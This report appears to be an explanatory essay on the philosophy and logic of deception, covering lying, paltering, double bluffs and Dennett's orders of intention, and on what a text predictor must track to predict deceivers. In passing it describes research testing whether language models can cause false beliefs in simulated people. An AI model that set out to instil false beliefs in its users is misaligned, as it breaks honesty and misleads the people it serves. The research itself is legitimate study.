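# Deception as second-order intention, and what predicting lies requires

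## Deceiving, lying and predicting a text: the basic terms

Deception is intentionally causing someone to believe something false. Philosophers ask what separates it from lying and from honest error. Psychologists use it to study how children come to understand other minds, and AI researchers now test whether language models can understand deception or deceive others. A simple example introduces the terms. A woman is selling her car, and her garage has told her that the gearbox is failing. When a buyer asks whether the gearbox is all right, she says, "It's fine." He believes her and pays the asking price.

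The seller's answer was false, it was a lie, and it deceived the buyer, but any one of these can happen without the other two. If the garage had missed the fault, her answer would have been false but not a lie, because she would have believed it. According to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. If the seller's husband had replaced the gearbox without telling her, "It's fine" would have been true and still a lie. The encyclopedia's example comes from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by sending them to a cemetery, but his comrade turns out to be hiding there.

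As a working definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving therefore requires success, but it doesn't require a statement. If the buyer distrusts car sellers and doesn't believe what the seller tells him, she has lied to him without deceiving him. She could also deceive him without lying, by truthfully remarking that she drove to the coast and back last weekend and letting him draw the conclusion. Philosophers call a true statement used this way a palter. She might also deceive him by turning up the radio during the test drive so that he can't hear the gears. Philosophers dispute almost every clause of both definitions, and some deny that lying requires any intention to deceive, but the car sale is a central case on nearly all accounts.

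Failed attempts to deceive matter as much as successful ones for predicting what people will say next. This report therefore uses "deceiver" for the person who tries to cause a false belief and "victim" for the person meant to hold it, whether or not the attempt works.

### Counting the orders of an intention

In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed grading minds by the attitudes one has to ascribe to them. An "intentional system" is anything whose behaviour people can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, including dogs, chess computers and, at a stretch, ivy growing toward the light. A second-order intentional system is one to which people also ascribe beliefs and desires *about* beliefs and desires, such as the belief that somebody else wants something. Each further level of nesting raises the order by one.

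The seller wants the money, which is a single attitude and therefore first order. She intends the buyer to believe the gearbox is sound, which is second order because the intention contains a belief. She also intends him to believe she is being frank, that is, to believe that she believes what she is telling him. This is third order because the intention contains a belief about a belief.

The third-order intention matters in the sale because the buyer can't see inside the gearbox, so the seller's word persuades him only if he thinks she believes it. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, hold that a liar normally aims to make the hearer believe falsely that the speaker believes the statement. In David Simpson's account, the liar aims at both deceptions, and deceives the hearer about the gearbox by deceiving him about her own belief. When she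 turns up the radio, she doesn't need the third-order intention, since the buyer need not think about her beliefs at all.

Higher-order intentions are not peculiar to dishonest people, however. An honest seller with a sound gearbox also intends that the buyer believe it is sound, and also wants him to take her as frank. Dennett, following the philosopher Paul Grice, finds third-order intentions in all genuine verbal communication. The difference between the two sellers is easiest to see in symbols. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, give a definition of lying from earlier work by Sakama and colleagues, which for the car sale comes to this:

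utter(seller, buyer, p) ∧ Bel(seller, ¬p) ∧ Int(seller, Bel(buyer, p))

The seller says p to the buyer, believes that p is false, and intends that the buyer believe p. If she believed p, she would be sharing her own belief, and her intention would still be of the same order. The mismatch between the belief she has and the belief she is trying to produce makes her a deceiver, and she has to keep track of both. *Neural correlates of deception in social contexts in normally developing children* makes the same point about real deceivers, that instilling a false belief requires keeping track of that belief as it forms in the other person. The seller's private knowledge is her side of the mismatch, the fault that she knows about and the buyer doesn't.

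Suppose someone reads a transcript of the sale and tries to guess the seller's next line. The reader believes that the seller intends the buyer to believe the gearbox is sound. This involves three attitudes, one more than the seller's own intention. A predictor is any system, human or machine, that assigns probabilities to how a text continues. If a predictor represents a deceiver, it adds this extra order, because it represents someone who represents someone else. Whether a machine's internal states deserve the word "belief" can stay open here, because Dennett's definition requires only that ascribing the belief helps people predict what the machine does.

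### Theory of mind, and a clash in the counting

*Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do. *Non-linearities in Theory-of-Mind Development* gives the example of a boy named Sam, who thinks his soccer ball is in the garage when it is in the garden. Typical five-year-olds who know where the ball is will predict that Sam looks in the garage, while typical three-year-olds will say the garden because they cannot set aside what they themselves know.

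Developmental psychologists count the attitudes that a person attributes and leave out the person doing the attributing. The child who works out that Sam thinks the ball is in the garage is using first-order theory of mind on their count, while on Dennett's she is already a second-order system. Most tests of language models have taken over the psychologists' habit. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *ToMATO*, call "A thinks that X" first-order and "B thinks that A thinks that Y" second-order. In *HI-TOM* (2023), a question about where Anne thinks that Sally thinks that Isabella searches for the milk is third-order. Applied to the car sale, the two counts differ by one all the way down:

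| Description | Dennett's count | Developmental count |
|---|---|---|
| The seller wants the money | 1 | 0 |
| The seller intends that the buyer believe the gearbox is sound | 2 | 1 |
| The seller intends that the buyer believe that she believes it is sound | 3 | 2 |
| A reader believes that the seller intends that the buyer believe the gearbox is sound | 3 | 2 |

The numbers in the right-hand column follow Top and colleagues, who count switches of perspective between people. Their count differs more from Dennett's when a person has thoughts about her own thoughts, which only Dennett counts.

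Papers on language models also differ in how they count orders. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) follows Dennett in counting "I think you believe" as second-order, and reports that most adults can reach at least the fifth order. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject of deception. Slater and colleagues gave language models goals such as making person A believe that an object is in a certain room, and let the models move people and objects around until A believed it. A model with that goal has a second-order intention on Dennett's count, but Slater and colleagues call it first-order because they count only the beliefs inside the goal.

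From here on, this report numbers orders of intention as Dennett does. It counts only the orders in the deceiver's intention, not the one that the predictor adds. A second-order intention is about someone's mental state, such as intending that the victim believe p. A third-order intention involves one more mental state, such as intending that the victim believe that the deceiver wants p. The developmental count is one lower, so orders from studies that use it need one added to match those used here.

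Neither count measures difficulty very well. Causing a true belief and causing a false one involve intentions of the same order, but Slater and colleagues found that false beliefs were much harder to cause. The model can cause a true belief just by having the person witness the right events, but to cause a false one it must also keep them from witnessing anything that would correct it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of achieving a false-belief goal were about a sixth of its odds of achieving a true-belief goal, and human participants also did worse on false-belief goals.

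Questions with long chains of "thinks that" can also be easy. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four people who all see a cake moved and know that the others saw it. Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is? The answer is the cake's new location, because a single event settles all four beliefs. The paper therefore defines a question's *effective order* as the number of distinct events needed to settle its successive layers, and finds that only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in *HI-TOM* have an effective order of four. On new questions that do require a separate event for every layer, four current models, answering directly, averaged 73.5% at first order and 20.0% at fourth (second and fifth by Dennett's count). Human participants who could not reread the stories got only a third of such questions right.

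In ordinary deception, the two people lack the shared view that makes the cake question easy. The seller heard the garage's verdict and the buyer did not, so no single event can determine what both of them believe.

### What predicting a text means

Predicting a text means assigning probabilities to the ways it might continue. Suppose a story about Sam has reached the words "Sam looks for his ball in the". One predictor gives "garage" a probability of 0.9 and "garden" 0.1. Another, reasoning like the three-year-old, gives "garage" 0.1 and "garden" 0.9. The story then continues with "garage".

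Each predictor's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next, so lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 for the actual next word gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three bits, and 1 gives zero. So the first predictor loses about 0.15 bits on "garage", and the one that went by the ball's real location loses about 3.3. The loss on a longer passage is the sum of the losses on its words, because the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities given to each word in turn.

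The score rewards calibration, because a predictor does best on average when it assigns each continuation exactly the probability it has given the text so far. The average loss is the sum of the text's entropy and a penalty that grows as the predictor's probabilities depart from the right ones. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text itself is, so that part of the loss remains even for the best predictor. The score does not depend on whether the text is true. When the next words are a lie, a predictor scores well if it assigned the lie a high probability.

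Language models begin as predictors in this sense. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model receives a stretch of text and outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over a very large body of text. Developers check progress on text kept out of training. They usually report perplexity, whose logarithm is the average log loss per token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, puts log-perplexity on the company's own code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. The lowest it can fall is the entropy of the data, which nobody knows.

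Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come after pretraining. A chat assistant that has been through them no longer simply continues a text as it would continue in the training data, so the points below about prediction fit pretrained models best.

Deceivers write some texts, such as the seller's advertisement or a con artist's letter. Other texts are about deceivers, including some novels, court records and transcripts of games. In both, what comes next often depends on a *hidden state*, a fact about the situation or about someone's mind that the text does not state. For example, the advertisement leaves out the fault, while a novel might disclose the fault on its first page but never mention what the buyer suspects. Which hidden states must a predictor track to keep its log loss low on text by or about deceivers?

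Predicting a lie does not always require modelling the deceiver's intention. Honest and dishonest sellers alike tell the buyer that the gearbox is fine, so a predictor can expect that sentence without knowing which kind of seller is speaking. Their replies are more likely to differ once the buyer asks to have his own mechanic look at the car. There may also be simpler ways to get a low score. A surface cue, meaning a feature of wording that goes with lying in some body of text, can improve a predictor's guesses even if the predictor models nobody's beliefs.

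## Deciding whether a text calls for a second-order intention

A predictor can treat the car seller as someone who means to cause a false belief or, with less work, as someone who says what sellers usually say. Dennett faced the same choice with animals and asked whether predicting what they do ever requires ascribing beliefs about beliefs to them.

### The argument from false beliefs

Dennett starts from Lloyd Morgan's canon, the principle that psychologists should credit an animal with no more mind than its behaviour requires. He takes this to mean that they should ascribe to it the lowest-order beliefs and desires that explain what it does. When a dog called Fido begs for his supper, it is enough to suppose that he wants it and expects to get it if he begs. Psychologists don't need to suppose that he is trying to make his master believe that he wants it. Fido may see his master as just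 a machine that responds to begging, much as someone who puts a dime in a candy machine expects candy without expecting the coin to make the machine believe anything.

Fido's master does form a belief, but it is a true one, so an observer can skip it and go straight from the hungry dog to the food. Deception seems to block this shortcut, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A first-order system treats others as a behaviourist would. It ascribes no beliefs to them and expects them to respond to their actual surroundings.
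2. This works only while their beliefs match their surroundings. An experimenter who tricks a laboratory animal can predict its behaviour from its false belief but not from what is really in front of it.
3. A deceiver tries to make the victim do something that suits the situation the victim believes in and does not suit the real one.
4. To explain the deceiver's choice of action, then, one has to ascribe an intention about what the victim believes.

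Dennett's test case came in a letter from Peter Ashley, whose dog had only one chair she could sleep in. One evening Ashley was sitting in it. The dog whimpered in front of him, and when that didn't work, she went to the front door and scratched at it. Ashley got up to open it, and she dashed back and took the chair. She seems to have had a third-order intention, that Ashley believe she wanted to go out.

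Dennett then offers a simpler explanation of his own example. Scratching is probably the dog's usual way of getting the door opened, so she may have learned only that Ashley walks to the door when she scratches, and she scratches because she wants him out of the chair. His belief that she wants to go out is false this time, but an observer can leave it out of the explanation just as easily as the true belief of Fido's master. The dog would have had to do something new to rule this explanation out, such as running to the window, looking out and growling suspiciously, which Dennett considers highly implausible in a dog.

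A victim's false belief is therefore not enough to show that the deceiver has a second-order intention. An observer can't explain the victim's behaviour by the real surroundings when the belief is false, but the deceiver may still be relying on a learned association. The case for a second-order intention holds only when the deceiver could not have learned the trick from its past results.

Some birds that nest near the ground pass that test but are still a difficult case. They pretend to have a broken wing and so lure a predator away from the nest. The bird has almost certainly not trained the local predators to follow it, yet few people credit it with a plan, because the behaviour is instinctive. Every bird of the species does it, even when staying on the nest would be better. Dennett nevertheless counts the bird as a second-order system, arguing that nobody can explain why the display evolved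 without mentioning the predator's false belief. On his account, neither the bird nor anything else has to think of deceiving the predator. This is consistent with his definition, but it treats explaining why birds have the display and predicting what this bird will do next as the same task. A simple rule, such as "drag a wing when a predator comes near", would be enough to predict much of what the bird does.

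His last example, which involves people, comes from a book on detecting fake antiques. It advises forgers, once they have finished ageing a table, to drill a hole right through it in a conspicuous place with a modern electric drill. The buyer will think that nobody would disfigure a table like that without a reason, so it must have been used in somebody's home, so the dealer did not have it made for the shop. The buyer may not go through these steps consciously and may just get a hunch that the table is genuine, but the reasoning still explains why the hole works, if it does.

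Nobody could predict that hole from the habits of furniture makers, or from the ordinary methods of forgers, who imitate age and wear. Predicting it requires working backwards from what an expert buyer will infer. At one step the forger's intention is third-order, because the forger intends the buyer to believe that some earlier owner wanted a hole there. The buyer does not need to think about the forger.

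### Telling a plan from a habit

Once the trick is in a book, a forger can drill the hole because the book recommends it. The same act can come from a plan in one case and from a routine in another. Courtland (2015), in *Detecting Animal Deception*, sorts such cases with a scale that Robert Mitchell proposed in 1986:

- **Level one** is a fixed appearance or action. Some butterflies have wingtips that look like the heads of their predators.
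- **Level two** is a fixed response to what another animal does. An angler fish moves its worm-like lure only when prey is present.
- **Level three** is learned. A dog limps because limping has brought it petting in the past.
- **Level four** is planned. The deceiver intends to deceive and adapts to what the victim has done before and is doing now.

Only level four requires a second-order intention. Courtland accepts the deflating explanation of Ashley's dog, puts the dog at level three, and asks what evidence could place an animal higher. A trick seen only once may be a coincidence, but an animal seen repeating it many times may have learned it by trial and error. Much of the evidence on primates consists of isolated sightings that researchers made while studying something else, and the critic Irwin Bernstein objected that a collection of anecdotes does not amount to data.

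Courtland's solution is to look for an animal that varies its methods while aiming at the same mental state. In outline, such a deceiver's behaviour has this structure:

deceiver acts → [victim's mental state X → desired outcome]

The brackets enclose what the deceiver represents. A level-three deceiver connects its act with the outcome but does not represent X, which comes between them. Courtland takes two conditions from Radu Bogdan's work on causal knowledge to indicate that a deceiver does represent X: it can bring X about in several ways (separability), and it can use X for several purposes (generality).

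A hypothetical example illustrates both conditions. Dominant animals keep a subordinate away from a watering hole until a rock rolls down the cliff by chance and scares them off. If the subordinate later rolls a rock down, it may have learned only that falling rocks clear the watering hole. If it makes a different noise from behind the cliff, it seems to understand that the others leave because they are afraid. The evidence is stronger if it also uses fear to protect its food or escape an attacker. Fear is not a belief, so the subordinate is controlling a mental state rather than deceiving anyone in the strict sense. But the same test applies to beliefs. The car seller who says "It's fine", mentions her trip to the coast and turns up the radio is trying to produce one belief in three different ways.

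Courtland stresses that the two conditions are a standard of evidence, not a definition. An animal might have second-order intentions and never display them. Courtland relaxes the standard for people because there is other evidence about human minds, including introspection. People also don't always plan their deceptions. Basketball players, for example, practise the head fake until they can do it without much thought.

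### Deception without an intention to deceive

The functional account, the main rival to the intentional account, does not require an intention to mislead. On this account, a behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, and its function is the effect that explains why it spread or persisted, whether through natural selection, learning or culture. For example, female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the answering flash of *Photinus* females and eat the *Photinus* males that fly down to mate. The imitation persists because it misleads the males, but the *Photuris* female only needs to connect flashing with food.

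Defenders of this account find the same pattern in people. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to widen their pupils because people found large pupils beautiful. One modern explanation is that pupils widen with sexual arousal. If it is correct, the women looked attractive partly because they gave a false impression of being aroused, and they could not have known this. On the functional account, they were deceptive but not deceitful, because deceit, unlike deception, requires an intention to mislead.

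The account still doesn't count accidents as deception. Low-ranking males of one monkey species sometimes give a leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join the group, and all the monkeys flee into the trees. This is deception because the false alarm works by misleading the others. A monkey that gives the same call because it mistakes a bush for a leopard has made an error.

The functional account explains several things that the intentional account handles badly. It covers deception by plants and insects, and it explains why people can feel tricked by someone who never meant to trick them. It also removes a paradox from self-deception, because nobody has to intend to make themselves believe what they already think is false. The functional account and Dennett's account both explain the broken-wing display by its effect on the predator's beliefs, but they differ over whether to call that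 a second-order intention.

The difference matters more for people, whose intentions may not match the function of what they do. Suppose an admirer tells one of the Venetian women that she seems to be in love with him. She has no reason to protect an impression she didn't know she was giving, and may laugh and correct him. The car seller has a reason to protect the impression she gives. A predictor who knows a person's intention can often tell what that person will do when the victim begins to doubt, but knowing why the practice spread isn't enough.

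### Stock patter and new lies

Under Dennett's rule, a predictor should ascribe a second-order intention when doing so lowers its log loss on the text that follows, compared with relying on habit alone. Ascribing one improves prediction of stock patter by almost nothing. For example, a fraudulent letter may announce that a distant uncle has left the reader a fortune and that only the transfer fee remains to be paid. The pattern is so familiar that a predictor can continue the letter without considering what the reader believes. Some senders may be copying the pattern too.

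Modelling a second-order intention improves prediction when the conversation takes an unexpected turn. Suppose the buyer remarks that his brother had the same model and its gearbox failed one winter. A seller who wants him to keep believing that her faulty gearbox is sound needs an answer that fits this new fact, agrees with what she has already said and leads him away from the fault. She might say that the manufacturer changed the part a year later. A predictor that relies on habit could guess that she will talk about gearboxes, but it would have no basis for ranking answers that protect the false belief above answers that confirm the buyer's worry.

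The predictor can weigh the possibility that she is a deceiver against the possibility that she is honest, without settling on either. For an invented example, let *q* be the probability that she is deceiving him, and suppose that a deceiver would make the remark about the changed part with probability 0.3 and an honest seller with probability 0.02. The predictor should then give the remark a probability of 0.3*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.1, this comes to 0.048, a loss of about 4.4 bits. If earlier hints had raised *q* to 0.5, the loss would be about 2.6 bits. The remark is also evidence of deception, so a predictor that started with *q* at 0.1 should then raise it to 0.03/0.048, or about 0.63. "It's fine" would leave *q* unchanged, because both sellers are equally likely to say it.

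Novelty also depends on what the predictor has seen before. Ashley's dog could learn only from her own experience, but a language model has processed an enormous number of conversations, so a reply that looks inventive may closely resemble something in its training data. Varied lies are therefore weaker evidence of tracking beliefs in a model than in an animal. The evidence is stronger if the predicted lie changes in the right way when the victim knows something different.

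On the other hand, texts often contain evidence that no observer of animals has. A novelist can write that the seller was determined to keep the buyer from finding out. A court record may give the verdict before it reproduces the letters. The predictor can then learn the intention from the text, but must still work out what the deceiver will do to carry it out.

### Seven definitions and what they add

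The working definition of deception is intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. It is the first of seven definitions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. The other six answer objections to it, and each points to a state it leaves out.

| Definition | What changes | Example | What to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | The starting point | The seller says that the failing gearbox is fine | What the deceiver believes, and what she wants the victim to believe |
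| D2 | The deceiver need not believe p false, as long as she does not believe it true | Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it is dangerous | Whether the deceiver has any view about p |
| D3 | Keeping a false belief alive also counts | The buyer already assumes that the gearbox is sound, and the seller heads off an inspection | What the victim believes already, and what might correct it |
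| D4 | The belief must rest on evidence that the deceiver produces | Andrew writes a book purporting to show that there are vampires in England, and Ben believes it. Operating on Ben's brain would not count | What evidence reaches the victim, and where it comes from |
| D5 | Removing or preventing a true belief also counts | Someone hides the part of a newspaper that reports an earthquake | Which truths the victim lacks or might forget |
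| D6 | Intentionally letting any of this happen also counts | An employee lets a colleague believe a news story that their boss resigned for health reasons, knowing that the company forced him out | What the deceiver could have said and did not |
| D7 | The intention is no longer necessary | Steffi mentions a talk on "Lewis", meaning David Lewis, and Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis | How a listener may misunderstand an honest remark |

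D7 comes from Chisholm and Feehan's 1977 paper on the intent to deceive. It is broader than the functional account, because it says Steffi deceived Paul even though she misled him by accident. Many philosophers reject it for that reason and say that she merely misled him. For a predictor, including such cases means looking for false beliefs that no one is trying to maintain. Steffi, for example, will probably clear up the confusion as soon as she notices it.

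Timing matters in D3. According to Chisholm and Feehan, a deceiver sustains a false belief if the victim would have lost it had the deceiver not acted. Such a deceiver may not need to act for a long time. If the buyer already assumes the gearbox is sound, the seller can talk about the tyres, and she needs to act only when he mentions a mechanic. A predictor that has kept track of his assumption can predict that she will change the subject at that point.

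Critics dispute whether D5 describes deception, arguing that keeping someone ignorant is different from misleading them. A person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia differs from one who thinks it is Riga. Whatever we call the two states, they lead to different continuations. Someone who knows he doesn't know the capital may ask, while someone who thinks it is Riga is more likely to book a ticket there.

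### Writing the kinds down in logic

Chisholm and Feehan sort deception into eight kinds, by its effect and by how the deceiver brings it about. In positive deception, the victim gains or keeps a false belief. In negative deception, the victim loses a true belief or never gains it. The deceiver can produce each of these four effects by commission (doing something) or by omission (letting it happen).

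Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, turned the scheme into modal logic, which adds operators for such things as belief and action to ordinary logic. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reproduces their eight formulas. With *d* for the deceiver and *v* for the victim, and in the notation used earlier for the car sale, the first one is:

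utter(d, v, p) ∧ Bel(d, ¬p) → makes(d, Bel(v, p))

The deceiver says p while believing it false, and this makes the victim believe p. The other seven come from changing the parts. For an omission, ¬utter(d, v, ¬p) replaces the statement, so that the deceiver fails to tell the victim the truth. The right-hand side has four versions:

- makes(d, Bel(v, p)): the victim comes to believe the falsehood.
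- lets(d, Bel(v, p)): the victim goes on believing it.
- makes(d, ¬Bel(v, ¬p)): the victim stops believing the truth.
- lets(d, ¬Bel(v, ¬p)): the victim goes on without the truth.

Adding the clause Int(d, Bel(v, p)) turns any of the eight into intentional deception and supplies the second-order intention. Other definitions instead derive intentions from a causal model of the agent's choices. Sakama and Caminada describe the reasoning as nonmonotonic, meaning that a further fact can cancel a conclusion. "It's fine" normally makes a buyer believe that the gearbox is fine, but not if he has just seen the garage's report.

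Heidenreich compared modal definitions of deception like these with the conditions that philosophers have proposed, and found that none met all of them. The eight formulas lack the evidence condition of D4. They also describe a deceiver who says what the victim is supposed to believe, so they leave out true statements that mislead.

A later paper handles more of these cases. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, define withholding information as follows:

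¬utter(d, v, p) ∧ Bel(d, p) ∧ Int(d, ¬Bel(v, p))

A deceiver who withholds p believes it, doesn't say it, and intends that the victim not believe it. The intention is what distinguishes deceivers from honest people, who also leave most of what they know unsaid, but whose silence doesn't depend on what the listener would do with the information. A job applicant who is hiding a criminal record may talk freely until the interviewer asks about the years he spent in prison. Sakama and colleagues also prove that anyone who lies that p thereby withholds not-p, so a prediction of the lie should include silence about not-p.

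For deceivers like Michael at the bridge, they use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, a statement by someone who believes neither that it is true nor that it is false:

utter(d, v, p) ∧ ¬Bel(d, p) ∧ ¬Bel(d, ¬p)

If the speaker also intends the listener to believe p, then according to another of their theorems the speaker either believes p and is sincere, believes not-p and is lying, or has no view and is bullshitting. A predictor can use a liar's beliefs, since she says the opposite of what she believes, but a bullshitter has no belief about p to use. For example, a salesman on commission who knows nothing about the product will call it excellent whatever its quality, so the predictor has to work from what he wants and what the customer will find credible.

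### True statements and expected distrust

A palter depends on an inference that the victim draws. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Sakama and colleagues call such statements half-truths. If *s* stands for "Valentino has been sick" and *r* for "Mary has not seen him", their definition requires all of the following:

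- Mary says *s*, believes it, and intends John to believe it.
- She believes that *r* is false, does not tell John so, and intends him to believe *r*.
- She does not think that he believes *r* already.
- She believes that John believes that if *s* is true, so is *r*. In symbols, this is Bel(Mary, Bel(John, s → r)).

The last condition requires more of a predictor than an ordinary lie does, because the predictor has to represent how Mary thinks John reasons as well as what she wants him to conclude. If John knew that Mary had been nursing Valentino, the same sentence would suggest that she *had* seen him, so she would need a different sentence. The predictor also can't look for a false statement, because there isn't one.

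In some ordinary lies, too, the speaker wants the listener to believe something beyond what is stated. A woman who doesn't want to talk to a telephone salesman says she has something on the stove. According to Sakama and colleagues, she need not care whether he believes she is cooking, as long as he believes she cannot talk. Many other excuses would work equally well, so a predictor that has identified her aim should spread its probability over several of them.

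In a double bluff, the deceiver tells the truth and expects the victim not to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says, "To Pinsk." Trofim calls him a liar and complains that Pavel said Pinsk to make him think of Minsk, when Trofim knows that Pavel is going to Pinsk. Pavel has not lied, since he believes what he said. If Trofim had concluded that Pavel was going to Minsk, Pavel would have deceived him with a true statement.

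Suppose a predictor is given that Pavel is going to Pinsk and wants Trofim to believe he is going to Minsk. These facts don't determine which town Pavel will name. If he thinks Trofim trusts him, he will say "Minsk", but if he thinks Trofim will assume the opposite of whatever he says, he will say "Pinsk". A predictor that assigns 0.8 to "Minsk" and 0.2 to "Pinsk" loses about 2.3 bits when Pavel says "Pinsk". One that is also given a history of years of mutual lying between them, and so assigns 0.9 to "Pinsk", loses 0.15. The right prediction depends on Pavel's belief about Trofim's trust, which may differ from how far Trofim really trusts him. An honest Pavel would also say "Pinsk", so the word alone doesn't show that he is trying to deceive Trofim.

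In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a crime boss, Maximilian, secretly believes that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant, and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. Maximilian can't expect Alessandro to believe this, because an informant would know better. He wants Alessandro to believe that Maximilian believes it. Maximilian therefore has the third-order intention without the second-order one that usually accompanies it, and a predictor that looked only for a false belief about informants would miss the purpose of the remark.

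In the other example, Mickey tells Danny on the telephone that "the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow". Both men believe the FBI is listening. The statement is false, and Mickey means it to deceive the agents, not Danny. To make sense of such a conversation, a predictor has to track who can hear it and who knows that they can.

### Lies that nobody is meant to believe

Philosophers use the term "bald-faced lie" for a statement that the speaker believes is false and does not expect anyone to accept as true. In one of the philosopher Roy Sorensen's examples, a doctor in an Iraqi hospital during the Iraq war tells a journalist, "I see no uniforms," although the journalist can see patients in uniform on the ward. Another philosopher, Don Fallis, describes a guilty man who says, "I did not do it," despite overwhelming evidence against him.

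Philosophers disagree about whether bald-faced lies are lies. On the traditional definition they are not, because the speaker does not intend the listener to believe the statement. Sorensen drops that requirement and counts any assertion the speaker does not believe as a lie. Andreas Stokke says that a liar proposes to make a falsehood part of the common ground, which is what everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes, whether or not they believe it. A speaker can do that even when his hearers know the truth. Critics reply that going along with something for the sake of conversation is too weak to count as asserting it. They also doubt that a speaker could want more than that when everyone knows the statement is false.

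A predictor can leave open what to call the statement, but it shouldn't ascribe the usual second-order intention. If the doctor wanted the journalist to believe him, he would probably explain the uniforms away or lead the journalist out of the ward. If he only wants to have said it, he is more likely to repeat the sentence and refuse to discuss it. To predict the second case, the predictor needs to know what he wants on the record and what both men already know. Negotiators who overstate their limits, each knowing that the other does too, may be in a similar position.

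A polite untruth may not be meant to deceive. When a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", both may understand this to mean that she does not want to see him. The servant does have a second-order intention, but the belief he intends to cause is true, so he has no false belief to maintain afterwards. The visitor will probably ask next to leave a message rather than ask when she went out.

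How to read each of these statements depends on context. Sorensen argues that a bald-faced lie must still be plausible in the narrow sense that someone who had only the statement to go on might believe it. A predictor given only a transcript of the hospital interview is in that position. Unless the transcript mentions the uniforms, the predictor cannot determine from the doctor's sentence whether he is lying to be believed, lying for the record or telling the truth.

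## Listing what a predictor must track, with a worked example

When a text leaves open whether a speaker is lying, a predictor has to spread its probability over the possibilities, and it predicts well only if it distinguishes the right ones. In the car sale, it needs more than "lying" and "not lying", because the gearbox's actual condition, the seller's belief about it and the buyer's belief about it can all differ.

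### Five hidden states

Five kinds of hidden state affect how a text about a deceiver and a victim continues:

| Hidden state | In the car sale | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The gearbox is failing | What a mechanic would find |
| What the deceiver believes about them | The garage has told her about the fault | Whether she fears an inspection |
| The deceiver's goal | She wants the asking price | What she hides, and when she gives up hiding it |
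| What the victim believes | He thinks the gearbox is sound | What he asks or does next |
| What the deceiver thinks the victim believes, including how suspicious he is | She thinks he trusts her | Which lie she tells, if any |

Any one of these can change while the other four stay the same, and the change tends to alter how the text continues. If the seller's husband has secretly replaced the gearbox, she still says "It's fine" and still dreads a mechanic, but the mechanic finds nothing wrong. If the gearbox is failing and the garage missed it, she says the same words sincerely and welcomes the mechanic, who finds the fault. If she knows about the fault but is selling to her sister and wants her to be safe on the road, she will probably admit it.

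The last two rows are easy to confuse. The seller's next words depend on what she thinks the buyer believes, while his reply depends on what he actually believes. Suppose the car has been leaking oil. If he has seen the leak and she doesn't realise it, she talks as before and he asks about the oil. If he hasn't seen it but she thinks he has, she may bring it up herself with an innocent explanation, and he will wonder what she is talking about. Similarly, a seller who thinks the buyer distrusts her may fetch the service book unprompted, but whether it satisfies him depends on how suspicious he actually is.

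### The motive behind a statement

One sentence can come from several combinations of belief and goal. Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, give the example of two colleagues at a water cooler. Jones believes that Smith earned a promotion on merit, and Pratt says that Smith got it by flattering the boss. What Pratt is doing depends on his view of his own statement and on whether he has an *ulterior motive*, a goal that he ranks above the ordinary norm of saying only what one believes:

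| Pratt's view of his statement | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| He believes it is false | Lying | Misspeaking |
| He has no view | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| He believes it is true | Paltering | An honest mistake |

A predictor cannot identify the right column from Pratt's beliefs alone, or the right row from the mere fact that he has a motive. Both matter for predicting what he says next. If Jones offers evidence that Smith deserved the job, Pratt may change his mind if he has made an honest mistake, but if he is lying to stir up trouble, he will probably look for another way to discredit Smith.

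Pandering also depends on what the speaker thinks the listener wants. A politician who tells a rally in Detroit that Michigan has beautiful trees is pandering if he says it because he thinks the crowd wants him to believe it, whether or not he actually does.

The motive also predicts behavior that the intention to deceive doesn't. *Reasoning About Deceit* (Bridewell and Isaac) describes a used-car salesman who says a car's wheels are in great condition. He may be lying, he may have no idea, or he may be truthfully drawing attention away from some other fault, but in all three cases he ranks selling the car above being truthful. Similarly, our seller wants the buyer to believe the gearbox is sound because she wants the asking price. Suppose the buyer now says he will pay in full but only wants the car for its body panels. She may well admit the fault, because his belief about the gearbox no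 longer affects the sale. A predictor that tracked her intention but not her motive would predict that she keeps denying it.

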